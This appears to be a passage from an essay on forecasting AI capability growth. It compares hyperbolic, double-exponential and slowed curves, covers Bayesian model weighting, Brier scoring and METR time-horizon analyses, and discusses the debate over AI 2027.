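This is the most realistic option if somebody has measured how long building takes, because m then comes from outside the growth data. Otherwise, the forecaster has to guess the number that matters most. Population researchers have used similar slowing terms. According to Sandberg, Sergey Kapitza removed the infinity from the hyperbolic model of world population by allowing for the limits of human reproduction, and Rein Taagepera added limits on technology and resources. Taagepera's model stays finite, but it can still switch from one kind of growth to another very quickly.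 Forecasters can score a slowing term by its errors on later measurements and check m directly against construction records.

Because nobody knows the right formula, a forecaster can use a weighted mixture of curves. Suppose each of the three curves in the first table starts with a weight of one third. For year 9, the k = 1 hyperbola predicts 10 units, the k = 2 hyperbola 6.3 and the double exponential 7.3. If the country then measures 7.0, with an error of about 10%, Bayes' rule cuts the weight of the k = 1 hyperbola to about 0.1%, and gives the k = 2 hyperbola 38% and the double exponential 61%. One year's data has almost ruled out an infinity in year 10, but has hardly helped to decide between an infinity in year 14.6 and none at all. The starting weights are a matter of judgement, and even a small weight on a hyperbola brings back the infinite average unless that curve has a ceiling.

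The last option is to leave the curve out of the published forecast and give a probability for a question with a finite threshold, such as whether computing power will exceed 100 units in year 12. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the answer is yes and 0.49 if it is no. Anyone can check the result, and the forecast contains no infinite value. But a single result is little evidence of a forecaster's skill, and the answer is yes whether the country has 101 units or a million. The forecaster also still needs some model to arrive at the 70%.

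Whichever option a forecaster chooses, how well a curve seems to fit depends on whether errors are measured in the quantity itself or in its logarithm. Ge and colleagues compared their curves with METR's exponential by squared errors in the time horizon itself, so the few longest horizons dominated the result. METR had fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a 10% error the same weight at every length. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. They also scored the curves on the same data they had used to fit them, which favours formulas with more adjustable constants.

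Scoring a model on data it was not fitted to avoids this problem. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They repeatedly fitted statistical models to four fifths of the data and scored them on the rest, using rules that reward forecasters for stating their true probabilities. The best models allowed difficulty to level off over a range where tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Increasing the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold. This means that growth in the time horizon can speed up or slow down for reasons unrelated to AI research.

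Nguyen and Fithian tested how well the models predict success on tasks. The models don't use release dates, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. We can't score a forecast of next year's systems until next year.

### Two opposite errors

Some people treat the infinity as a prediction. In the invented example, they would predict something extraordinary in year 10, although two other curves fit the data and give between 9 and 12 units for that year. The forecast of infinite population in 2026 shows that a curve can stay accurate for decades and still be wrong about the date when it reaches infinity.

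The impossibility of infinite computing power is a reason to reject one value of one curve, but not a reason to expect slow growth. Others dismiss the whole forecast because of it. If they then fall back on the exponential that doubles every 3.6 years, they will expect 9 units in year 12. The double exponential gives 48 units for that year and the curve with a one-year slowing term gives 29, and neither curve ever becomes infinite.

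Sandberg warns against this second error. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also produce infinities, and physicists take these as signs of where the theories stop applying. He argues that a growth model's plausibility depends more on how well it fits past and present growth than on how it might break down in the future. By that standard, the k = 1 hyperbola deserves some weight in year 8 but would lose nearly all of it if the measurement in year 9 were 7.0.

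People who follow AI closely can also underestimate fast growth. In mid-January 2026, when the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, a researcher who later joined METR published forecasts for the year. A month later, in *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, the researcher wrote that the forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

In the debate over *AI 2027*, Mowshowitz defended the use of flawed models. He wrote that if a model reaches a singularity, producing "Obvious Nonsense is an acceptable failure mode". He agreed that the forecasters should have been less certain of their constants, but he thought titotal was holding their forecast to the standards of physics, which no forecast of AI could meet. People have to decide what to do about AI anyway, and he knew of no better attempt to forecast it.

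His argument about decisions is good. People who refuse to use any imperfect model still act on some expectation, usually that things will go on much as before, and nobody has tested that expectation more carefully than the model. The argument supports publishing a rough model with its assumptions stated, so that critics can find the mistakes, as they did with *AI 2027*.

A hyperbolic trend gives unreliable forecasts even before its singularity. The curve 10/(10 − t), with t in years, takes nine years to reach 10 units and passes every higher level in the tenth. If a government uses it to forecast when computing power will reach 1,000 units, the predicted date falls about four days before computing power becomes infinite, and is no more reliable than the prediction of infinity.
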